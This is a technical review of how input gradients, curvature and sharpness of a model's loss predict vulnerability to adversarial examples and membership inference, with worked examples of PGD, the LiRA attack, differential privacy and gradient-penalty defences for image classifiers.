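# Loss Sensitivity as a Predictor of Adversarial and Privacy Vulnerability

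## Losses, gradients and the attacks they are used to predict

Loss sensitivity is how much a machine-learning model's loss, the number that measures its error, changes when the model's input, weights or training set changes slightly. Researchers study it largely because of two security problems. An attacker can fool an image classifier by altering a picture too little for a person to notice, and can sometimes work out whose records a model was trained on by querying it. Attacking the model tests for either weakness directly, but the strongest privacy attack can take hundreds of times as much computation as training the model. Gradients and curvature measures usually take far less, so researchers have proposed several of them as proxies for the attacks.

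### Loss, gradient and curvature

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts its weights θ. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each variable. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Differentiating the loss with respect to each input pixel, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives and describes the curvature of the loss. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, summarizes that curvature in one number.

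With the gradient g and the Hessian H at a point v, one can estimate the loss after a small move d:

L(v + d) ≈ L(v) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The first-order Taylor estimate drops the last term, which the second-order estimate keeps. For example, the loss L(a, b) = a²b + b² equals 6 at a = 1, b = 2, where its gradient is (4, 5) and its Hessian has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). If both variables increase by 0.1, the first-order estimate is 6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 6.9, the second-order estimate is 6.95, and the true value is 6.951. If both increase by 1, the estimates are 15 and 20 and the true value is 21, so the gradient alone gives a good estimate near the starting point but a poor one further away.

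Curvature also matters wherever the gradient is close to zero. Training pushes the average gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, so near the end of training, the effect of a small weight change on the average loss depends mostly on the Hessian. Ordinary training does not minimize the loss over the inputs, which is one reason work on adversarial inputs began with the gradient.

Whether a change counts as "small" also depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. For the gradient (4, 5) these are 9, about 6.4, and 5. An attacker who can change each variable by up to 0.1, an ℓ∞ limit, can raise the loss by about 0.9, which is 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the best change is in the direction of the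 gradient and raises the loss by about 0.64. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that the norm used to limit the change determines which norm of the gradient to compute. An attacker can match the sign of each change to the sign of the corresponding gradient entry, so the small effects add up, whereas those of random noise would mostly cancel. Even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 entries whose effects can add up in this way.

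### What changes: the input, the weights or the training set

Authors use "sensitivity" for changes to three different objects, and each relates differently to an attack. In its taxonomy, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers partly by what they control, and the categories correspond well to these objects.

An attacker who controls the test input can mount an evasion attack by feeding the model an adversarial example. The sensitivity measure and this attack both concern how much the loss changes when the input changes.

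Model poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's parameters, is the attack that corresponds directly to sensitivity in the weights. Researchers seldom measure sharpness, the rise in loss after a small change to the weights, to study this attack. They use it as an indicator of adversarial or privacy risk, but adversarial inputs and membership queries don't change the weights. Any link between sharpness and those attacks therefore needs to be supported by an argument or an experiment.

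An attacker who can insert or alter training records can poison the data. In membership inference, a privacy attack, the attacker changes nothing and tries to tell from one trained model whether its training set included a particular record. If leaving the record out would have produced nearly the same model, the attacker has little to detect. Memorization scores and leverage scores measure how much a model depends on a single example.

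### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define a classifier's adversarial vulnerability as the probability, over random inputs, that some change no larger than ε alters the predicted label. An attack that finds such a change shows that the input is vulnerable, but an attack that fails may have missed one that exists, so measured success rates are lower bounds on vulnerability.

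The simplest gradient attack takes one step, adding ε times the sign of the input gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, and Π returns any step that leaves the permitted region around the original input to that region. Although its name refers to descent, PGD seeks to increase the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their evidence came from two small image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits)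 and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), but the method became widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

PGD requires gradients, which normally means access to the weights, known as white-box access. A black-box attacker can only query the model or build adversarial examples on a similar model and hope they transfer. The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. It depends heavily on the attacker's access. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against weaker black-box and transfer attacks.

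*No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer score, the average number of PGD steps at which the model still classifies the image correctly. The paper compares pairs of CIFAR-10 models with nearly equal accuracy, one trained on a larger set of images that a data-valuation method rated low and the other on a smaller set that it rated high. The average was 3.85 steps for the models trained on low-rated images and 1.33 for those trained on high-rated images. Such a score can distinguish between models that a full-length attack would reduce to the same near-zero accuracy.

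### Membership inference and how to score it

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker knows the record's true label, can query the model, and can draw more data from that source. Seeing the model's weights as well helps little. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that white-box attacks, which use this access, sometimes bring marginal gains.

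Training lowers the loss on training records, so the obvious attack is to call a record a member if its loss falls below some threshold. Carlini and colleagues found that this attack was right about 60% of the time against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable. Some images are easy for any model, so a low loss is poor evidence of membership. A very high loss, however, was reliable evidence that an image was not in the training set.

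For this reason they recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of training records (members) an attack identifies while wrongly accusing very few non-members. An attacker who ignores the model and accuses one record in a thousand at random would accuse about 0.1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Guessing therefore achieves a true-positive rate of 0.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an accusation at those rates doesn't change the odds that a record is a member. The loss-threshold attack did worse, with a true-positive rate of 0% at the same false-positive rate. Many studies also report the area under the curve (AUC) of true-positive against false-positive rates, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, but this average gives most of its weight to error rates that no serious attacker would accept.

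In the same paired comparison, Liu and colleagues report true-positive rates of 0.11% and 0.16% for one attack on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Random guessing would give a true-positive rate of 0.1%, so the small gap between the two models is weak evidence about practical danger. On a face-recognition dataset, the same attack reached 0.32% and 1.51%, which is much firmer evidence of a difference.

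### The likelihood ratio attack and its price

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, corrects for the fact that some records are easier than others. The attacker trains many reference models, also called shadow models, on random subsets of data from the same source, so that half of them include the record in question and half do not. Each one returns a probability p for the record's correct label, and the attacker converts it to s = log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve. This gives one normal distribution for models trained with the record and another for models trained without it. The attacker then queries the target model, obtains its own value of s, and computes

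Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the normal density with the given mean and variance. A large ratio points to membership. With 256 reference models, LiRA identified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. What that is worth depends on how common members are. If half the candidate records are members, about 99% of the accusations are correct; if one in a hundred is, the figure drops to about 46%.

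Training the reference models is the computationally demanding part. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model, so a set of 256 takes about 26 hours on the same hardware. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) overstates the requirement as hundreds of models per sample, since the same set can be used for every record in a dataset. However, the reference models should share the target's architecture and training recipe, so a target with a different architecture or recipe needs a new set.

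Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, measured a median of 20.6 GPU-hours per image model with only 64 reference models. At that rate, screening fifty candidate designs would take about a thousand GPU-hours. They estimated that a single attack on a billion-parameter language model would take 932 GPU-hours. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to study LiRA at that scale, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

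Auditors can save money by training fewer reference models, and *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) notes that many later studies use only 64 or 128 and so test against a weakened attack. How much weaker is less clear. For a language model, Hayes and colleagues gained only 0.2% in AUC by going from 128 reference models to 256. For image models at a 0.1% false-positive rate, an extrapolation by Dodd and colleagues implies a true-positive rate about 17% higher with 256 than with 128. The two results are compatible, since AUC depends very little on performance at very low false-positive rates.

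These requirements are hardest to meet where someone has to check many models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) describes secure research facilities that hold sensitive data, where owners must show that a model does not disclose personal information before the model can leave. LiRA is also an imperfect standard for judging a proxy. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records it flags at extremely low false-positive rates change considerably between training runs, although its ranking of records is more stable.

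### Differential privacy

Attacks measure leakage after the fact. Differential privacy, the subject of a guide by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, limits it in advance. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of trained models by a bounded amount. Formally, a randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

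Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This ε is unrelated to the ε used earlier for the size of an input change. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The inequality also limits membership inference. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a given record was in the training data, the left side is the attack's true-positive rate and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack can exceed a true-positive rate of about 0.27% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however many reference models it uses.

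The standard method for training with differential privacy limits how far each example's gradient can move the weights and adds random noise. Jebreel and Sánchez cite its heavy computation and loss of accuracy as reasons few deployed systems use it. The privacy guarantee is a property of the training procedure and covers all datasets, so it can't be established by measuring the gradients or curvature of one trained model.

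### Three jobs for a proxy

Researchers use proxies to compare whole models, to rank the examples within one model, and as quantities to reduce during training. Evidence for one use is often taken as evidence for the others, but the experiments give good reason not to do this.

Dodd and colleagues give the clearest example of a loss statistic that predicts how vulnerable a model is without showing which records are most at risk. Their statistic is the share of held-out records whose loss is higher than that of nearly every training record. It takes seconds to compute, and across 37 image classifiers it accounted for 94% of the variance in LiRA's true-positive rate (R² = 0.944). They also tested a score that tracks each record's loss during training, which they regard as the best method for finding the records most at risk. When condensed into one number per model, that score had an R² of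 only 0.803. Their own statistic cannot rank records because it gives a single figure for the whole model. Raw losses don't identify the most exposed records either, because the members that LiRA exposes most clearly have low losses on the finished model, just as easy non-members do.

A statistic that compares models well within one family may not do so in another. When Dodd and colleagues tested the same statistic on the Pythia language models, using a reference attack that needed less compute, its R² fell to 0.281, while the loss-threshold attack reached an AUC of 0.862.

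A proxy used as a training target must meet a stricter condition than one used only for prediction, because lowering it has to reduce the risk. A correlation across models that weren't trained to lower the proxy doesn't establish this, since an optimizer may find ways to lower the proxy that leave the risk unchanged or increase it. For small input changes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that penalizing the input gradient is equivalent, to first order, to training on adversarial examples. No such proof supports reducing sharpness to protect privacy. In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 models with a method that seeks flatter solutions. Test accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.1%, but LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate also rose, from 8.8% to 12.5%.

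## The input gradient as a measure of adversarial vulnerability

Of the sensitivity measures, the input gradient is the most directly linked to an attack. For a small enough change to the input, the size of the gradient determines how much an attacker can raise the loss, which can be proved in a few lines. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stated this result in general form, tested it on trained networks, and used it to argue that image classifiers become more vulnerable as images get larger.

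### From the gradient to the increase in loss

Let g be the input gradient at an image x, and let δ be the attacker's change. The first-order estimate of the increase in loss is

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g·δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the δ that makes this sum as large as possible within a size limit ε. The limit usually applies to an ℓp norm, ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). This formula gives the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms at p = 1 and p = 2, and it approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about such sums, sets a ceiling:

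g·δ ≤ ‖δ‖p · ‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

No permitted change can therefore push the estimate above ε‖g‖q. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the attacker reaches that ceiling with

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖q^(q−1)

This change has an ℓp norm of ε, because (q − 1)p = q. Its dot product with the gradient is ε · Σ|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖q^(q−1), which equals ε‖g‖q. So, to first order, the best attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the input gradient, where the ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The table shows the two limiting cases and the ℓ2 case.

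| Limit on the change | Best change for the attacker | Increase in loss, to first order |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: each entry changes by at most ε | ε times the sign of each gradient entry | ε‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ2: the change has length at most ε | A step of length ε along the gradient | ε‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1: the entries change by at most ε in total | The whole change on the entry with the largest gradient | ε‖g‖∞ |

The result concerns the loss, but adversarial vulnerability depends on whether an attack changes the label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a separate term, adversarial damage, for the average increase in loss under attack. A large increase may leave the label unchanged if the model was very confident, and a small one may flip it if the model was nearly undecided. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes two adversarially trained models whose average loss after 20 steps of PGD differed by only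 0.052, yet whose accuracy under strong attack differed. Even an exact measurement of the average loss under attack would not have shown which model was more robust.

### A classifier with 3,072 inputs

The estimate is easy to check by hand for a linear model. Suppose a logistic classifier takes 32-by-32 colour images, each with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the total. The margin m is this total, negated for one of the two classes so that a positive margin always means a correct prediction, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose also that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and that the model classifies some image correctly with a margin of 1.5, which gives the correct label a probability of 82%. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255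 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Changing one pixel by that amount moves the margin by only 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006. But the attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all of them lower the margin, and the total is then

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

The margin falls to −0.43 and the label flips. The probability of the correct label drops to 39%.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker by 8/255. About half of the changes raise the margin and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The changes are independent, so their variances add, and the typical size of the total shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Here it is √3,072 × 0.0006, or about 0.035. The attack moves the margin 55 times as far with changes of the same size, which is why a classifier can be almost unaffected by noise and still be easy to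 fool.

The gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel is the weight times the probability of the wrong label, which is 0.18 at the start. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is about 11.2, so the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is 11.2 × 8/255, or about 0.35. The true increase is about 0.73, from 0.20 to 0.93. The estimate is too low because the slope of the loss with respect to the margin steepens from 0.18 to 0.61 as the attack makes the model less confident. The second-order estimate, which includes the curvature, is 0.63. With a limit of 1/255, the first-order estimate would be 0.044 and the true increase 0.049, so the gradient alone would be accurate enough for most purposes.

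### Why larger images could make a model more vulnerable

To make perturbation limits comparable across image sizes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the permitted change per pixel, ε∞, constant. The corresponding ℓp limit is ε∞ · d^(1/p), where d is the number of inputs. If a typical entry of the input gradient has magnitude a, the gradient's ℓq norm is roughly d^(1/q) · a. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the product of the limit and this norm is roughly ε∞ · d · a for every p. The damage therefore stays constant as images grow only if a shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

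The usual way of initializing a network makes the entries shrink more slowly than that. It draws each unit's incoming weights at random, with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. For a unit connected to all d pixels, a typical weight has size 1/√d, and the worst-case shift in the margin grows as d/√d = √d. The weights of 0.02 in the example are close to this size, since 1/√3,072 is about 0.018. A 256-by-256 image has 64 times as many inputs as the example, so the initial weights would be an eighth as large. The worst-case shift would be eight times as large, while the typical effect of random noise would stay the same.

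In a deep ReLU network, the derivative of an output score with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and zero otherwise. (A ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.) If the weights are uncorrelated and average zero, the cross-terms in the squared sum vanish on average, so the expected square of the derivative is the number of paths times one factor for each layer. For a unit with n inputs, that factor is the variance of its weights, 2/n, times the probability of one half that the unit is active, or 1/n. In a fully connected network with d input pixels, the number of paths is the product of the hidden layers' widths, and the factors multiply to 1/d divided by that same product. The widths cancel, so the expected square is 1/d and each derivative has a typical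 size of 1/√d, however deep or wide the network is.

This proof assumes that each unit is active half the time regardless of the weights, and that the weights in different layers are independent. The version for convolutional networks also assumes that every pixel has equivalent paths to the output, which holds except near the edges of the image. It doesn't cover residual connections, which let signals skip layers and are common in modern networks. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts. More importantly, training makes the weights depend on one another, so the theorem describes only untrained networks.

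To find out what happens after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. They trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images didn't depend on the size, but the average ℓ1 gradient norm on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Training on PGD examples weakened the trend, and strong enough training of this kind removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. They found much the same dependence when they shrank real 256-by-256 photographs instead of enlarging small ones.

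Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, repeated this kind of comparison with newer networks and several defences. They trained 192 models on three image collections, each scaled to between 64 and 400 pixels per side, and measured the mean squared change per pixel at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images. If the √d rule held exactly, this figure would fall by a factor of 39 from the smallest images to the largest, matching the increase in the number of pixels. For the most robust model at each size, it fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and by more than 20 on a task of identifying which generator had made an image. For undefended models, it fell by a factor of 7 to 28 on the food photographs and 8 to 130 on the generator task, depending on the architecture.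 The rule therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly, but the rate depends heavily on the task and the network.

Their results also bear on a rival explanation, which attributes the trend to the data. Several theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class of images is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. When classes are this concentrated, the lower bound from one of these theorems falls below zero and is uninformative. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already argued that natural images don't meet the theorems' assumptions and that the vulnerability therefore comes from the classifiers. The newer measurements support that objection, although Malekzadeh Goradel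 and colleagues leave open how much of the trend comes from the networks and how much from the geometry of the data.

### Gradient norms and measured vulnerability

The main evidence for using the gradient norm as a proxy is another CIFAR-10 experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They trained networks of one architecture with several defences, including gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples and PGD examples, and varied the strength of each. They then compared each network's average gradient norm with its vulnerability to PGD. The results for the different defences lay on nearly the same curve, so the gradient norm predicted vulnerability whichever defence a network had been trained with. They also tested ten of the networks with other attacks, including DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The measured vulnerability depended on the attack,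 but for each attack it rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

These attacks could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the limit in the worked example. A first-order estimate should work well at that size, though it was biased even for smaller changes. For the enlarged images, the average gradient norm at the unperturbed inputs was only about half the norm that the measured increase in loss implied for the region around them. A constant factor of two would matter for estimating the loss under attack, but it wouldn't change the ranking of models.

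The same association holds in more recent networks and at a larger scale. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared publicly available models for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of white-box and black-box attacks, at a limit of 4/255. A ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and two sizes of Swin, a vision transformer, all had 0% accuracy under attack after ordinary training. The adversarially trained versions kept between 35% and 60%, and their average ℓ1 gradient norms were 53 to 104 times smaller. A gap this large makes it easy to tell a defended model from an undefended one, but it gives less evidence of how well the norm would rank models that are closer together. The three undefended models had norms between 2,408 and 3,892 but the same 0% accuracy.

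The same comparison gives some evidence about individual images. For the adversarially trained base-size Swin, the average gradient norm was 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded. However, more than half of the images in the second group were misclassified before any attack. The gradient is usually large on such images because the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gap between the two averages therefore overstates how well the gradient norm would identify vulnerable images among those that the model classifies correctly.

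### Training images give a misleading reading

The average gradient norm also depends on whether it is measured on training or test images. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, gradient norms on the training set fell steadily after about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and stopped depending on image size, even without any defence. On the test set, they rose and remained proportional to √d. Someone who measured gradients only on training images would conclude that the model was becoming safer while its vulnerability on new images was increasing.

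One likely reason is that, with the cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is a sum over the wrong labels, with each term proportional to the probability that the model gives to that label. Training pushes these probabilities towards zero on the training images, which shrinks the gradient. The model is sometimes confidently wrong on test images, and the gradient stays large on those. This difference between training and test images can also help an attacker infer whether an image was in the training set. A small gradient on a test image does not prove safety, because very confident predictions can produce gradient masking, in which adversarial examples lie close to an image despite its small gradient.

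Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest as a further explanation that a network's gradients tend to return to their large initial values away from the training images. They also found that the test loss began to rise after roughly 40 to 50 epochs, although the test error was still falling, and that vulnerability tracked the loss. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest reduced accuracy slightly and vulnerability considerably.

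### Penalizing the gradient

If large input gradients make a model vulnerable, an obvious defence is to penalize them during training. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed such a penalty in 1991, before research on adversarial examples began. It adds the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient to the loss. They hoped that a model less sensitive to small input changes would do better on new data. They called the method double backpropagation because each update uses two backward passes. The first computes the gradient with respect to the input, and the second computes how the size of that gradient depends on the weights.

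Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the first-order equivalence between such a penalty and training on adversarial examples as follows. Suppose that each training step averages the loss on the original image and the loss on the worst image within distance ε:

½ [ L(x) + L(x + δ) ]

By the dual-norm result, L(x + δ) is approximately L(x) + ε‖g‖q. Substituting this gives

L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖q

The second term is a gradient penalty of weight ε/2 on the original images. Training on ℓ∞ attacks corresponds to penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Training on ℓ2 attacks corresponds to double backpropagation, except that double backpropagation squares the norm, which puts more weight on the images with the largest gradients.

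The two methods should therefore give similar models when ε is small, and they did in the CIFAR-10 experiments. At matching strengths, gradient penalties and adversarial examples produced nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy. PGD training offered no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the penalties. The choice of ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm in the penalty also made little difference, since the two norms rose and fell together across the networks. The approximation becomes inaccurate for larger ε. In the logistic example with a limit of 8/255, the mixed loss is 0.57, whereas the penalized loss is 0.38.

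### Gradient penalties against adversarial training

Adversarial training requires a lot of computation because every step of the attack needs another gradient with respect to the input. Much of the interest in gradient penalties is due to the possibility that they provide similar robustness with less computation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with a gradient penalty resisted adversarial examples made to fool other models, which is a weaker test than a white-box attack. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided the second backward pass by estimating the penalty from the difference between losses at nearby points. They trained ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards and reported results competitive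 with adversarial training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the earlier results, including those of Finlay and Oberman, as inconclusive or poor on large datasets. In the most thorough comparison so far, they trained two models from the same pretrained Swin transformer, one with an ℓ1 gradient penalty, using only unaltered images, and the other on adversarial examples from three-step PGD with a limit of 4/255. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet without an attack and under AutoAttack at three limits.

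| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty took about 63% of the computing time of adversarial training. The difference in accuracy grows from 0.4 percentage points at the smallest limit to 4.5 at the largest, as expected, since the penalty matches adversarial training only to first order. The difference might have been larger at the smaller limits if the adversarial training had also used smaller attacks.

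Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the activation function. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the input gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly between regions of inputs, which makes it hard to reduce in small steps. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs, trained with the gradient penalty, reached 6.8% accuracy under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 16.9%. With GELUs, which are smooth, the same training gave 30.0% under attack and 60.3% on unaltered images. Adversarial training worked with both activation functions, giving 31.6% and 32.6% under attack. The penalty did work on the ReLU networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, most likely because they defended against much smaller changes and could use a weaker penalty. The ReLU network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues failed at the penalty strength needed to withstand a 4/255 attack.

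The comparison also shows that ranking models by gradient norm can put them in the wrong order once the norm has become a training target. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained their most robust penalized model by increasing the penalty, and it reached 52.5% accuracy under attack. Its average input gradient was slightly smaller than that of the adversarially trained model, but its accuracy was 3.6 points lower. In another experiment, they trained a model to concentrate its gradients on the edges of objects in the image, without constraining their size. That model kept 35% accuracy under attack, so the direction of the gradient can affect robustness too.

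Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly develop penalties that are faster to compute or more specialized, and adversarial training remains the standard for comparison. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalizes the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. This norm is the largest ℓ2 norm of any row, and it limits how far a small input change can move any single output. A fast estimate of the norm makes the penalty practical, and the penalty improved ordinary accuracy and robustness on two datasets of small images, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Updating the penalty only once every few training steps kept its advantage over other regularizers and added almost no computation.

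A gradient penalty is also useful for models for which adversarial training is hard to define. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) discusses models that score the visual quality of images. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a classifier can train on it with the old label. But the alteration may lower the picture's quality, making the old score incorrect. Adversarial training therefore has to adjust the scores of the attacked images, whereas a gradient penalty uses only the original images and their scores.

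Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do not use the input gradient. Within a region where the same ReLUs are active, a network is a linear function of its input, and they use the pattern of active units to find a few directions in which this function is especially sensitive. Removing those directions from adversarial changes reduced the success rate of an attack on MNIST digits from 28% to 9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25%. A single direction can involve every pixel, so this is compatible with small effects adding up over thousands of inputs. They then trained networks with a penalty on the response along the sensitive directions. This matched 40-step PGD training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, with less than an eighth of the computation, but fell behind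 for larger changes. Like the gradient penalty, their method describes the network only very close to each image.

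## How a vulnerable model can have small input gradients

In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, models with smaller input gradients were harder to fool. But small gradients imply robustness only if four assumptions hold. The gradient must be small because small input changes barely affect the model's decision, not just because the model is confident. The gradient at an image must also reflect how the loss changes over the distances an attacker can reach. The computed gradient must be accurate. Finally, the attacker must be limited to small changes in the space where the gradient was measured, which is seldom true for text.

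### Confidence flattens the loss

Multiplying every weight of the earlier 3,072-input logistic classifier by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing its sign, so the classifier makes the same decisions. The attack that changes each pixel by 8/255 also moves the margin ten times as far, so it still flips the label.

The gradient of the loss, however, almost disappears. In the gradient, the weights are multiplied by the probability of the wrong label. The weights have grown tenfold, but that probability has fallen from 0.18 to 0.0000003.

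| | Original weights | Weights multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the attack | 1.5 | 15 |
| Margin after the attack | −0.43 | −4.3 |
| Increase in loss, first-order estimate | 0.35 | 0.000006 |
| Increase in loss, second-order estimate | 0.63 | 0.00006 |
| True increase in loss | 0.73 | 4.3 |
| Margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of its gradient | 6.2/255 | 6.2/255 |

For the scaled classifier, the first-order estimate is too low by a factor of about 700,000. The second-order estimate is hardly better, because the Hessian of the loss contains the same tiny probability. Ordinary training also pushes models toward larger weights, which keep lowering the cross-entropy after the model has classified the training images correctly. A difference in gradient norm between two models may therefore partly reflect a difference in confidence.

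Dividing the margin by its gradient, as in the last row, solves this problem. Scaling the weights multiplies both by ten, so the ratio stays the same. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ limit, this ratio is exactly the change per pixel at which the label flips. With many classes, one can calculate the ratio for each wrong class, using the raw scores (logits) that the model later converts into probabilities, and take the smallest. But in a deep network this gradient varies from point to point, so the ratio at a single image is only an approximation.

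### Curvature and the loss further away

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate the first-order estimate when the change is not infinitesimal, although this didn't happen for the very small changes they tested. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 4/255. A one-step attack left 38.0% accuracy, whereas 20-step PGD left 0.2%. So for more than a third of the images, an adversarial example existed within the allowed change, but following the gradient at the original image did not find it. A further 20 epochs of training on adversarial examples raised these accuracies to 61.0% and 56.9%. The network was much more robust, and the one-step attack, which uses a single gradient, came much closer to matching PGD.

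Their analysis shows how curvature helps an attacker. Let c be the increase in loss needed to change the label, ‖g‖ the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. If the gradient points in that direction, a move of length r raises the loss by about ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c gives the shortest successful move:

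r* = (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

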